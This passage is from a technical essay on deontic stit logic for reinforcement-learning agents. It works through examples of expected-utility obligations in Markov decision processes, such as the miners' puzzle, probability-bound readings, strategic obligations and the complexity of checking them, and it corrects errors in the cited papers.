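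The laws provide little support for expected utility in particular. Their proofs assume only that the set of optimal actions is not empty and, for the law about two agents, that any two agents' actions share a history. The same proofs would work for an operator that required whatever all the *worst* actions guarantee.

One law is wrong as printed. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write "ought implies can" as

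⊗[α cstit: A] ⟹ [α cstit: A].

But the right-hand side means that the agent *does* see to it that A, so the formula would make it impossible to violate an obligation. The five-history tree is a counterexample. At m, the obligation to ensure B holds on every history, including h1. On h1 the agent takes K1, which doesn't guarantee B, so the left-hand side is true and the right-hand side is false.

The proof in their appendix establishes something weaker, that at least one available action guarantees A. The matching formula has a possibility operator:

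⊗[α cstit: A] ⟹ ◇[α cstit: A].

This is true in the tree because the agent could have taken K2. The proof that an agent has no conflicting obligations cites the misprinted law, but the corrected law is enough for the proof.

In *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, van Berkel and Lyon (2026) formalize ten meanings of "can", some stronger than others. The corrected law is their "ought implies ability", which also holds in Horty's logic. EAU satisfies four weaker readings as well, such as that whatever is obligatory must be possible. It fails the other five because they all require that the obligation could go unmet, whereas under EAU an agent ought to ensure whatever is inevitable.

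The strictest reading, control, requires that the agent be able to ensure A and also be able to ensure not A. Even the obligation to ensure B fails this test, because at m the agent can fail to guarantee B by taking K1, but neither K1 nor K2 guarantees that B is false.

### Whose probabilities?

Under EAU, an agent's obligations can change when a probability changes, even if the actions and values stay the same. Suppose a gambler's true chance of winning is 0.45, but the MDP contains an estimate of 0.55. The model then implies that the gambler ought to bet, although at the true chance the gambler ought to keep the money. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write the probabilities with the agent as a subscript, Pr_α, but take them from the MDP, where they could be measured frequencies, a designer's assumptions or estimates that the agent has learned. A model checker can prove that an obligation follows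 from these probabilities, but it can't prove that they are accurate.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, give separate operators to obligations that depend on the facts and obligations that depend on beliefs. In their main example, a patient needs surgery and an anesthetic that is deadly on a full stomach. The patient has just eaten, but a mistake in the chart leads the anesthesiologist to believe otherwise. Giving the anesthetic is worth 1 if the stomach is empty and −1 if it is full, and withholding it is worth 0. Their logic contains three kinds of obligation:

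- The objective ought applies dominance to the actual situation. The stomach is full, so the anesthesiologist ought to withhold the anesthetic.
- The subjective ought applies dominance across all the situations that the agent cannot tell apart. Giving the anesthetic is better in one and worse in the other, so the anesthesiologist has no obligation either way.
- The doxastic ought uses expected utility and the agent's own beliefs. If the anesthesiologist is 90% sure that the stomach is empty, giving the anesthetic has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the anesthesiologist ought to give it.

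The patient dies, but the anesthesiologist did what the doxastic ought required, which Ramírez Abarca and Broersen regard as a good reason to excuse the death. Agents in their logic always know their doxastic obligations but may not know their objective ones, as in this case.

EAU comes closest to the doxastic ought when the MDP contains the agent's own estimates. But an agent in an MDP always knows which state it is in, and the anesthesiologist doesn't. A modeller could merge the two possible patients into one state and let chance determine the stomach's contents only after the anesthesiologist acts. The obligation would then match the anesthesiologist's beliefs, but the tree would misrepresent a settled fact as open.

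Other people's choices are a further source of uncertainty. Broersen (2011), in *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic*, assigns each agent beliefs about what the others are choosing at the same moment. For example, someone may push a door to open it, believing that nobody is holding it shut. If two people are behind the door and the agent thinks they will leave it alone with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Broersen's operator expresses that an agent makes a choice with at least a given chance of success. An attempt is a choice that gives the highest available chance, so buying a lottery ticket can be an attempt to win the jackpot.

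Multiplying the probabilities of different agents' choices assumes that the choices are statistically independent. This is a stronger assumption than the independence of agents in ordinary stit logic, which requires only that every combination of choices be possible. Two drivers who react to the same traffic light can satisfy that requirement even though their choices are strongly correlated. An MDP avoids the multiplication because it has one probability for each overall result. But it treats other people as part of the environment, with fixed probabilities that may become inaccurate once those people adapt to the machine.

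### The miners' puzzle

Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, A or B, and nobody outside knows which. Water is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block the miners' shaft, all ten live, but if they block the other, all ten die. If they block neither, the water spreads across both shafts and only one miner dies.

| | Miners in A | Miners in B |
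|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 saved | 0 saved |
| Block B | 0 saved | 10 saved |
| Block neither | 9 saved | 9 saved |

Most people would block neither. But suppose the miners are in fact in A. Their location is already settled, so they are in A in every history through the present moment, and blocking A saves the most lives. Both DAU and EAU then imply that the rescuers ought to block A, which is useless advice because the rescuers don't know where the miners are.

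As with the anesthetic, a modeller can treat the location as a chance event that follows the decision. No action dominates another, so DAU then doesn't oblige the rescuers to choose any particular option. Under EAU, if the miners are in A with probability p, blocking A saves 10p miners on average, blocking B saves 10(1 − p) and blocking neither saves 9. The rescuers ought to block A if p is above 0.9, block B if p is below 0.1, and block neither if p is between 0.1 and 0.9.

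Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, represents the rescuers' ignorance directly. Deontic Action Model Logic combines a logic of knowledge with a number for how desirable each possible world is. An agent ought to perform an action if it leads to the highest average desirability over the worlds the agent considers possible. Blocking either shaft saves 5 miners on average and blocking neither saves 9, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

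The average gives all these worlds equal probability, and Cignarale leaves explicit probabilities to future work. Without them, the result can depend on how finely the modeller divides the possibilities. Suppose shaft A has ten tunnels where the miners might be, and the model contains a separate world for each tunnel but only one world for shaft B. Blocking A now saves 100/11, or about 9.1, miners on average, so the rescuers ought to block A, although they have learned nothing new about where the miners are.

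If two actions tie for the highest average, the agent ought to perform each of them, even though it cannot perform both, whereas under EAU it ought to ensure only what both actions guarantee.

Cignarale reads the formula O(α|φ) as "the agent ought to perform α under the assumption that φ". But the definition requires only that φ be true after the action and that the action have the highest average utility over *all* the worlds the agent considers possible. "Assuming that the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A" is therefore false, because blocking neither still has the higher average utility. The assumption makes a difference only if the rescuers learn that it is true, which removes the worlds where the miners are in B.

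A second example concerns the duty to share information. Alice is choosing between two drugs for a patient. One almost always works but is useless for patients with a certain allergy, while the other works 40% of the time for everyone. Alice doesn't know whether the patient has the allergy, so the first drug has an expected utility of about 50 and Alice ought to give it. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If Bethany tells Alice, the expected utilities become 0 and 40, and Alice ought to give the second drug.

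Intuitively, Bethany ought to tell Alice. But in Cignarale's model, telling Alice and staying silent have the same average value for Bethany, because in both cases she considers two worlds possible, one for each drug, with values 0 and 40. The average doesn't depend on which drug Alice is likely to choose. Cignarale's formula favors telling Alice only because it also requires Alice to learn about the allergy. In an MDP that included Bethany's choice and Alice's predicted response, staying silent would be worth 0 and telling her 40. EAU would then yield the obligation to tell without the extra requirement, but only if the modeller had predicted Alice's response correctly.

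## What does it mean for a policy to satisfy an obligation?

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses the example of a drone that carries biohazardous material across a city to a hospital. Its designers want it to avoid a children's playground with probability at least 0.75. By the definition of ⊗, the drone ought to ensure this if the probability bound holds on every history in every optimal action. But on any single history, the drone either enters the playground or stays out. The bound applies to the total probability of the histories on which it stays out, so the PCTL statement is true or false in a state, not on a history. It is therefore unclear what it means for every history in an action to satisfy the bound.

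### Three readings of a probability bound

Under the literal reading of the definition, either every action guarantees a bound or none does, because a bound has a single truth value at a moment.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas require a probability bound to hold for every policy. Under this convention, "the road is clear at the next step with probability at least 0.8" is false for the car behind the truck, so no action guarantees it, not even trying to pass. Its negation is true on every history, so every action guarantees the negation, and the car "ought" to ensure it. Yet trying to pass is the only optimal action, and it gives the car exactly a 0.8 chance of a clear road.

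The first-action reading, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use in practice, fixes only the next action and requires the bound to hold under every later policy. Their 2022 program checks the bound with PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. They write that action K2 in their five-history tree guarantees at least a 0.5 chance of H, although the agent could have taken K1 and then K3, which gives H no chance.

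Under the first-action reading, the negation of "the chance is at most 0.5" is not equivalent to "the chance is more than 0.5", although the two are equivalent in ordinary probability. Suppose the car waits once. The statement "the chance of ever reaching clear road is at most 0.5" is false, because a car that then keeps trying to pass gets there with probability 1. Waiting therefore guarantees the statement's negation. But it doesn't guarantee "the chance is more than 0.5", because the car might wait forever.

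The policy reading fixes every choice and evaluates the bound in the induced Markov chain. Each event then has exactly one probability, so negation works normally. For the car behind the truck, the readings give different obligations:

| Content of the obligation | Literal | First action fixed | Whole policy fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear at the next step, probability at least 0.8 | no | yes | yes |
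| Clear within two steps, probability at least 0.9 | no | no | yes |
| Clear within two steps, probability at most 0.96 | yes | yes | yes |

In the second row, a car that tries again if its first attempt to pass fails has a 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 chance of passing. A car that gives up after one attempt has only a 0.8 chance, so the first action alone doesn't guarantee 0.9. The last row holds on all three readings because no policy can exceed 0.96.

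### Obligations for a whole strategy

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) added obligations for whole policies to the logic. The idea comes from Horty's chapter *Strategic Oughts* (2001), which treats a strategy as a function from moments to actions available at those moments and compares strategies by dominance. The 2024 paper compares policies by expected utility instead.

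In that version, a strategy π assigns one or more available actions to each moment, and H(m, π) is the set of histories that can unfold from m if the agent follows π. The formula [α s-stit: A], for "strategically sees to it that", is true at m/h if some strategy allows h and guarantees A on every history in H(m, π). A strategy is optimal if it contains only optimal actions, at every moment. The strategic obligation is then:

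⊗[α s-stit: A] is true at m/h if H(m, π) ⊆ |A| for every optimal strategy π.

For probability bounds, this inclusion has the same problem as before. The policy reading instead requires that, for every optimal policy π that picks a single action at each moment, A is true at m in the Markov chain induced by π.

The printed definition of H(m, π) also mistakenly requires a history to belong to the strategy's chosen actions at every moment from m onwards, including moments the history never passes through. In the original five-history tree, the optimal strategy takes K2 at m and would take K3 at m′, which the agent reaches only through K1. No history belongs to both K2 and K3, so H(m, π) is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the agent would have a strategic obligation to ensure everything, including contradictions. The condition should cover only the moments on the history. The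 paper's examples follow this corrected version, since they list all five histories for a strategy that allows every action.

To show what the new operator adds, the paper raises the value of h1 from 7 to 10. Taking K1 and then K3 is certain to produce h1, so this strategy is worth 10, compared with 7.5 for K2. Since A is true on h1, the agent has a strategic obligation to ensure A. It has no such obligation when choosing a single action, because K1 also allows the histories where the agent takes K4 and A is false.

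If every optimal action guarantees that a statement about histories is true, then every optimal strategy guarantees it too, because every history of an optimal strategy lies in an optimal action.

Calling a strategy optimal whenever each of its actions is optimal works for discounted rewards, but not for every way of valuing histories. Suppose a van can cross a bridge at any step. Crossing is worth 10 whenever it happens, and never crossing is worth 0. At each step, waiting is as good as crossing, because the van can still cross later. Always waiting therefore counts as an optimal strategy even though it is worth 0, so the van has no strategic obligation ever to cross. With discounting, each delay lowers the value of crossing, so waiting is no longer as good as crossing.

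The operator [α s-stit: A] is weaker than its name suggests, because it requires only that some strategy allowing the history guarantees A. Suppose the car's first attempt to pass the truck succeeds. The history is the same whether the car would have tried again after a failure or given up. Trying again gives the car a 0.96 chance of reaching clear road within two steps, while giving up after one failure gives it only 0.8. On this history, the car "strategically sees to it" that its chance is at least 0.9, even if its actual policy was to give up. An inspector therefore needs the car's policy, not just a log of one successful run, to establish that the car meets a strategic obligation.

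### If the agent will choose badly later

Actualists and possibilists in ethics have long disagreed about whether an agent's future mistakes affect what it ought to do now. Cohen and Timmerman's *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism* traces the dispute to an argument in deontic logic against the coherence of utilitarianism. Horty used strategic obligations to analyze the dispute.

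PhilPapers' *actualism and possibilism in ethics* describes the disputed cases. An agent can do something well, do it badly or not do it at all. Doing it well is best and doing it badly is worst, but an agent that starts will in fact do it badly.

The five-history tree with h1 worth 10 becomes such a case if the agent would take K4 at m′. K1 followed by K3 is worth 10, K2 is worth 7.5, and K1 followed by K4 is worth 6.8. Possibilists hold that the agent ought to take K1, because it could then take K3. Actualists hold that it ought to take K2, because taking K1 would in fact lead to a value of only 6.8.

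EAU is possibilist, since the quality of an action assumes the best choices afterwards. But reinforcement learning also has an actualist measure. In Makarova and Abbas's algorithm for improving policies, the value of an action is what the agent gets by taking it and then following its *current* policy. If a machine's policy is fixed, that policy specifies what the machine would do later.

The difference matters to an engineer who can override only a controller's first action. Suppose the controller takes K2 at m but would take K4 at m′. Forcing it to begin with K1, as its strategic obligation requires, lowers its expected utility from 7.5 to 6.8. The engineer should either change both choices or leave the first alone.

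### Having an obligation and meeting it

An agent has a strategic obligation if optimal behavior guarantees its content. Whether the agent meets the obligation depends on its actual policy. In the original five-history tree, where h1 is worth 7, the optimal strategy takes K2. The agent therefore ought to ensure B, whichever strategy it follows:

| Strategy | Expected value | Guarantees B |
|---|---|---|
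| K2 | 7.5 | yes |
| K1, then K3 | 7.0 | no |
| K1, then K4 | 6.8 | yes |

The worst strategy makes B certain, while the second-best makes it false. An agent can therefore meet an obligation and still do worse overall than an agent that violates it.

Makarova and Abbas write that an agent meets its obligation if it is acting optimally. This is correct as a sufficient condition, because optimal behavior guarantees the content of every obligation. But they then equate satisfying an obligation with acting optimally. By that standard, an agent that takes K1 and then K4 fails to meet its obligation to ensure B, even though B is certain.

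*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) also ties compliance to a particular policy. It first identifies an obligation with a set of trajectories, so an agent would comply by following any trajectory in the set. For obligations to achieve a moral goal, though, it trains a neural network that picks one action in each state and counts only that action as fulfilling the obligation. If two routes lead equally well to a person in need of rescue, an agent that takes the one the network didn't pick counts as failing, even though it reaches the person.

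Makarova and Abbas distinguish two rewards that could define "optimal". In their example, a home care robot reminds someone to take medication, helps with the shower and prepares breakfast. The mission reward favors finishing these tasks quickly. Social norms require that breakfast follow the shower on most days, and that medication follow breakfast except on fasting days. The obligations come from a second, "deontic" reward, which nobody has written down. If they came from the mission reward instead, a robot that maximized it would automatically meet all its obligations, and its policy would need no correction.

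They claim that finding the best policy for the mission among those that satisfy an obligation is the same as finding the best among those that maximize the deontic reward. The five-history tree is a counterexample. Suppose its original values are the deontic ones, and the mission reward is 100 for K1 followed by K4 and 0 otherwise. If the agent only has to make B true, its best policy is K1 followed by K4. If it has to maximize deontic value, it must take K2 and gets no mission reward. Makarova and Abbas's algorithm uses the more permissive test, since it accepts any policy whose Markov chain satisfies the obligation's content.

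The two problems would coincide if the deontic reward made all the satisfying policies optimal, and no others. For a probability bound, this can be impossible. Suppose three actions reach a goal with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and otherwise lead to a dead end. Under a bound of 0.75, the first two actions comply and the third doesn't. If the goal is worth g and the dead end d, the first two are equally good only if

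0.9g + 0.1d = 0.8g + 0.2d,

which means that g = d. But then the third action is just as good. No assignment of rewards to states can therefore make exactly the two compliant actions optimal. A weaker aim is possible here, since rewarding only the goal makes the 0.9 action optimal, and that action complies.

Even the weaker aim may fail for other formulas. According to Makarova and Abbas, earlier work shows that rewards on states cannot capture some requirements in linear temporal logic, and they suspect the same is true of PCTL. A designer would then have to assign values to whole histories, and would need a logical rule to decide which histories deserve high values. Makarova and Abbas recognize that this is circular, because stit logic is supposed to derive obligations from values.

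### Policies that choose at random

A policy can also assign probabilities to actions. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which has a reward of 10 and is safe with probability 0.5, or a slow route, which has a reward of 0 and is always safe. The robot must be safe with probability at least 0.75. The fast route violates this bound, so the best deterministic policy is to take the slow route, for a reward of 0. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, it is safe with probability 1 − 0.5p and its expected reward is 10p. The bound allows p up to 0.5, where the expected reward is 5.

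*Adapting to Ethical and Social Norms in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Abbas, Shea-Blymyer and Shrestha, 2024) adjusts these action probabilities to make a policy satisfy an obligation. A year later, Makarova and Abbas exclude stochastic policies because, where an optimal policy exists, an optimal deterministic one often does too. This is true when an agent only maximizes discounted reward in a finite MDP, but the robot example shows that it can fail when there is a constraint, and the problem Makarova and Abbas set out to solve has one.

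Their proof that the algorithm stops gives a better reason. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies, so a process that improves the policy at every change must eventually end. The same argument wouldn't work for mixtures, because there are infinitely many of them.

Mixtures also face a moral objection. Before the robot draws its route, it is safe with probability 0.75. Once it has drawn the fast route, it is safe with probability 0.5, but it can still take the slow route because the draw isn't binding. Someone injured on the fast route could reasonably complain that the robot took it even though its risk was known to exceed the permitted level.

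The defense is that the bound may apply to a whole fleet rather than to single trips. Makarova and Abbas note that engineers often derive such thresholds from the failure rates of components and a broader case for the system's safety. If 0.75 is a fleet-wide rate, the mixture is no worse than a single route with a safety of 0.75, since both produce about 250 unsafe trips in 1,000. But if the bound is meant to protect each person the robot meets, the mixture violates it on half the trips.

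Excluding random policies doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a traffic light at the robot's first stop is red or green with equal probability and doesn't affect safety. A deterministic policy can take the fast route on green and the slow one on red. Measured from the initial state, the robot is safe with probability 0.75 and earns 5 on average, as with the mixture. Makarova and Abbas evaluate the obligation only in that state, so they would accept this policy.

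It therefore matters *when* the bound must hold. For constraints, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* requires the agent to remain sufficiently unlikely to violate the constraint throughout its sequence of actions. The traffic light policy fails this requirement because its chance of safety drops to 0.5 on green. But a machine can't always meet the requirement. Even if the drone makes only good choices, a gust might carry it to a place where no action gives it a 0.75 chance of avoiding the playground. A fairer standard would require the machine to meet the bound wherever some policy still can, and to follow the safest available policy elsewhere.

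Random policies can also change which obligations an agent has. Suppose the left and right lanes are equally good for a car, and other drivers need to know where it will be. Consider the statement "the car will be in the left lane with probability at least 0.9, or in the right lane with probability at least 0.9". The two deterministic policies, always choosing left and always choosing right, both satisfy it, so the car ought to ensure it. But choosing a lane by coin toss is just as good for the car and gives each lane a probability of only 0.5. If the coin toss counts as an optimal policy, the car no longer has this obligation.

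### Obligations that follow a violation

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies once an agent has violated another obligation. For example, a robot ought to keep a medicine cabinet full, but if it isn't full, the robot ought to place an order next. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* expresses this as a conditional: if α ought to ensure A, and A is false, then α ought to ensure B next.

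The paper tests this on the drone, which in Abbas and colleagues' account moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1. Because a checkpoint carries a high reward, the drone ought to reach it at the next step with probability at least 0.7. If the drone ends up to the north instead, it ought to return to the start with probability at least 0.6, so that it can try again. To check this conditional obligation, the researchers forced the drone north and confirmed that it then had the obligation to return.

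It evaluates the two obligations at different moments, and the formula is sensible only if it does the same. If both applied to the drone's first step, the optimal policy would have to put the drone at the checkpoint with probability at least 0.7 and at the start with probability at least 0.6. These add up to 1.3. A formula that matches the check therefore needs the operator X in front of the second obligation:

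⊗[α s-stit: P≥0.7(X checkpoint)] ∧ X north ⟹ X⊗[α s-stit: P≥0.6(X start)].

Even this formula doesn't describe a violation, because being in the north is neither necessary nor sufficient for one. The drone's duty is to give itself at least a 0.7 chance of reaching the checkpoint. A drone that heads for the checkpoint but slips north has fulfilled that duty. If it heads north on purpose, it violates the duty, because it has only a 0.1 chance of reaching the checkpoint. This is still a violation if the drone happens to slip and land at the checkpoint.

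The general pattern, in which A itself is false, would have the right meaning, but the policy reading can't express it with only one policy. If the agent ought to ensure A, then A is true in the chain of the optimal policy. In that chain, "α ought to ensure A, and A is false" is a contradiction, so a conditional with that antecedent is true for any B. Forcing the drone north avoids this by taking the drone off its optimal path.

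A more direct solution is to evaluate formulas relative to the agent's actual policy as well as a moment and a history. The optimal policies would still determine the obligation, but whether A is true would depend on the agent's own policy. In 2022, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas proposed adding a policy to the index of evaluation so that an obligation could belong to a plan the agent had adopted. They expected this to be easy to check, but thought its effects on the logic needed more work.

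The obligation to return to the start also doesn't depend on any earlier duty. From the northern position, the drone faces the same rewards and probabilities whether it slipped there, flew there on purpose or began there, so the check would succeed in all three cases. If designers want a drone to report a deliberate detour but not a slip, they have to include the direction it chose in the MDP's state and set the rewards so that reporting is optimal only after the wrong choice.

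## How far do checks on Markov decision processes scale?

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas have built two programs that check obligations on a Markov decision process (MDP). The 2022 program checks obligations about the next action, and the 2024 program checks strategic obligations, which are about a whole policy. Both compute what is optimal, then pass the remaining question to an existing probabilistic model checker.

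### The two algorithms

Suppose a warehouse robot starts at a dock and has to reach a shelf. It can drive there directly, which succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it stuck permanently in an oil spill. Or it can enter a side aisle and then either continue to the shelf or park in the aisle. Entering the aisle and continuing to the shelf always succeed. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step at the shelf and nothing elsewhere, and the discount factor is 0.9.

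The shelf has a value of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, and the aisle has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The expected value of the next state is 0.8 × 10 = 8 if the robot drives directly and 9 if it enters the aisle, so entering the aisle is the only optimal first action. The designer wants to know whether the robot ought to ensure that it eventually reaches the shelf with probability at least 0.95.

The 2022 program, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe it, has three steps:

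1. Value iteration finds all the optimal first actions.
2. For each optimal action, the program builds a model in which the agent has no other action at the first moment.
3. The model checker PRISM checks the content of the obligation on each model. The agent has the obligation if every model passes.

According to the PRISM documentation page *Adversaries*, PRISM considers every possible way of making the choices in an MDP. Once the robot is in the aisle, one of these ways is to park there forever, so the lowest probability of reaching the shelf is 0. The program therefore finds no obligation.

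The 2024 program, presented in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, uses value iteration to find one optimal policy. It deletes the transitions this policy doesn't use, then runs Storm, another probabilistic model checker, on the remaining Markov chain. The robot's optimal policy is to enter the aisle and continue, which uses four of the model's seven transitions. In this chain the robot reaches the shelf with probability 1, so it has the strategic obligation.

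As in the algorithm for automata, step 2 of the earlier program must restrict only the first choice of action, even if the agent returns to its first state. If the program removed "wait" every time the car was behind the truck, a car that failed to pass would have to keep trying, and PRISM would compute its probability of getting clear as 1 instead of 0.8.

### The cartpole test

Cartpole is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning in which a controller pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole balanced on it. The cartpole MDP in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* has 50,000 states, 15 actions per state and over 3 million transitions. The grid used to test the 2022 program had only 14 states the agent could occupy.

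Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested 20 formulas on an old laptop processor. Checking whether the agent had an obligation took roughly 21 to 25 seconds, while checking whether any policy satisfied the formula took roughly 47 to 63 seconds. The second check involves only the temporal formula, not optimality.

The obligation is cheaper to check because the optimal policy has already settled every choice. When Storm searches for a suitable policy, it has to compare 15 actions in every state. For a formula such as "reach the goal", the highest probability x of success from state s satisfies

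x(s) = max Σ Pr(t|s, a) × x(t),

where the maximum covers the actions a and the sum covers the next states t. This equation spares Storm from trying the policies one by one, which would be hopeless, because the number of ways to assign one of 15 actions to each of 50,000 states has more than 58,000 digits. In the induced Markov chain there is no maximum to compute, and fewer than 200,000 transitions are left.

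The chain has less than a fifteenth of the MDP's transitions, but checking it still took between a third and a half of the time. Some of the work, such as reading in the model, presumably doesn't shrink with the chain. Value iteration also has to process the full MDP, but its result doesn't depend on the formula, so a designer checking many obligations needs to run it only once.

### How the cost grows

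Much more is known about the complexity of checking temporal formulas than about the complexity of checking obligations. Baier, Hermanns and Katoen survey the field in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*. Checking a PCTL formula on an MDP takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and linear in the length of the formula.

Formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL) can take more computation to check than PCTL formulas. PCTL requires a probability bound around each temporal operator, while LTL allows several operators inside one bound, as in "with probability at least 0.9, the robot eventually reaches a point from which it is always safe". The model checker turns the LTL formula into an automaton and then makes it deterministic, and each step can increase the automaton's size exponentially. Deciding whether some policy satisfies an LTL formula with probability 1 is 2EXPTIME-complete, so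 this doubly exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. The quantity 2^(2^n) is 256 for n = 3 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5.

In their 2022 program, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe the content of obligations as PCTL but allow any LTL formula inside the probability bound, so the linear scaling of PCTL checking doesn't apply to every obligation a designer can write.

Finding a policy that satisfies a PCTL formula is harder than checking the formula. Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL*, explain that a model checker may use a different policy for each probability bound in a formula, whereas synthesis requires one policy for all of them. For example, a car behind a truck can make sure that it eventually gets clear, and it can make sure that it never does, but no single policy does both. With only one bound, the highest achievable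 probability settles the matter. With several bounds, possibly nested, the difficulty depends on the kind of policy:

- For deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, synthesis is NP-complete. A proposed policy is easy to check, but every known method of finding one can take exponential time.
- For randomized policies that depend only on the current state, the best proven limit is exponential time.
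- For policies that depend on the whole history, Bordais and colleagues report that the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm solves every case.

Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, disagree about the last case. They call it undecidable in their introduction but list it as unknown for randomized policies in their table, because the proofs they cite concern slightly richer logics. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since their version of PCTL has no operators with a step limit, such as "within five steps", which Bordais and colleagues include. They also found a fragment of PCTL with nested bounds for which a form of value iteration finds a policy that satisfies the formula whenever slightly stricter bounds could also be satisfied.

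These results determine how hard it is to check a strategic obligation exactly. If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so the agent ought to ensure "not A" exactly when no policy satisfies A. A program that could check all strategic obligations could therefore solve the synthesis problem. For policies that depend only on the current state, this makes the obligation check coNP-complete, so an optimal policy that violates the content is easy to verify but may be hard to find. For policies that depend on history, which the definition of a strategic obligation allows, Bordais and colleagues report that synthesis is undecidable, so the obligation check is too.

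| Question | Concerns | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does an MDP satisfy a PCTL formula, with each bound covering all policies? | temporal formula | polynomial in the MDP, linear in the formula |
| Can some policy satisfy an LTL formula with probability 1? | temporal formula | doubly exponential in the formula |
| Does some deterministic, state-based policy satisfy a PCTL formula? | temporal formula | NP-complete |
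| Does one given optimal policy satisfy a PCTL formula? | obligation, if no other policy is optimal | polynomial |
| Do all optimal deterministic, state-based policies satisfy a PCTL formula? | obligation | coNP-complete |

All of this assumes that the agent can see which state it is in. Baier and colleagues note that when it can't, even whether some policy's expected discounted cost exceeds a threshold is undecidable. So a checker that starts by finding an optimal policy has no exact method that works in every such case.

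### When several policies are optimal

The 2024 program is fast because it checks a single optimal policy, although the definition requires the obligation's content to hold for every optimal policy. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas acknowledge in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* that their program breaks ties between optimal policies.

Suppose driving directly to the shelf succeeds with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8. The expected value of the next state is now 9 for both first actions, so there are two optimal policies:

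| Policy | Value of next state | Reaches the shelf | Ends in the spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the aisle, then continue | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Drive directly | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Under the definition, the robot has no obligation to reach the shelf with probability at least 0.95, because driving directly is optimal and reaches it with a lower probability. If the program happens to keep the route through the aisle, it reports this obligation anyway. If it keeps the direct route, it reports that the robot ought to ensure at least a 0.1 probability of ending in the spill.

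A negative answer from the program is still reliable, apart from numerical errors, because if all optimal policies satisfy the content, so does the one the program keeps. Only positive answers are in doubt. In the interval test for automata, the program may keep too many actions and miss obligations, so its negative answers are in doubt instead.

If the obligation's content is a PCTL formula with one probability bound, the program should keep *every* optimal action, delete the rest, and compute the lowest probability over the remaining policies. For the robot, this is 0.9, which correctly rules out the obligation. The check still takes polynomial time. Asking PRISM for an optimal policy wouldn't be enough, because it generates only one per query.

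With several bounds, the repair can fail because the model checker may again use a different policy for each bound. But the program could at least report whether any reachable state has more than one optimal action. If no reachable state does, a positive answer needs no repair.

### Rounding errors and small changes

As with automata, numerical errors in value iteration can hide a tie. The estimates usually start at 0 for every state. After n rounds, the estimate for the shelf is 10 × (1 − 0.9^n). The estimate for the aisle lags one round behind because the aisle gets its value from the shelf. The estimate for driving directly is therefore 0.9^n higher than the estimate for entering the aisle, even though the two actions are equally good. After 50 rounds, these two estimates are 8.954 and 8.948. A program that kept only the action with the highest estimate would always choose the direct route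 and wrongly report an obligation to risk the spill.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest treating utilities as equal if they differ by less than a small ε. This detects the tie, but it can also create false ones. If entering the aisle were better by less than ε, the program would count both routes as optimal and miss the obligation to reach the shelf. A false tie is the better error for a safety check, although it also produces false permissions.

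An obligation can also depend on a tiny difference in the rewards. In the tied example, a reward of 0.001 for being in the aisle makes the aisle route the only optimal one and creates an obligation to reach the shelf with probability at least 0.95. A penalty of 0.001 makes the direct route the only optimal one and creates an obligation to run at least a 0.1 risk of the spill. The two rewards differ by 0.002, and probably nobody can state the value of a step in an aisle that precisely.

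A designer can measure how sensitive an answer is to errors in the rewards. If every reward may be wrong by up to e, the value of a state may be wrong by up to e / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and the difference in value between two actions may be wrong by twice as much. With γ = 0.9, this is 20e, so if the best action leads the second-best by more than 20e in every state that the optimal policy can reach, reward errors of up to e cannot change the obligations. With γ = 0.99, the lead has to exceed 200e.

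### A model compiled from samples

The 50,000-state cartpole model was built using a method from *DeepAveragers* (Shrestha, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which turns recorded experience into a finite MDP called a DAC-MDP. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. To predict what an action does in a given state, the method finds the k most similar recorded states in which the same action was taken. In the basic version, each of the k recorded next states gets probability 1/k. The reward is the average of the k recorded rewards minus a penalty, which is a constant C times the distance to the recorded states.

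In most of their experiments k is 5. With so few records, a model can easily miss a rare event. Suppose an action makes the pole fall with probability 0.1, and the model relies on five independent records of that action. The chance that none of the five contains a fall is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. If none does, the model gives a fall zero probability, and a model checker will wrongly conclude that the action can't make the pole fall.

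The penalty keeps the optimal policy away from situations that the data hardly cover. Shrestha and colleagues found it essential, since their cartpole policies were extremely poor without it, even with 100,000 records. But the penalty is part of the reward, so it also affects the obligations. An agent may be obliged to stay near a certain position only because the records are dense there. A designer could test for this by changing C and repeating the check.

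Without further assumptions, as Shrestha and colleagues point out, the policy that is optimal in the model can be arbitrarily bad in the real system. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its real value V satisfies

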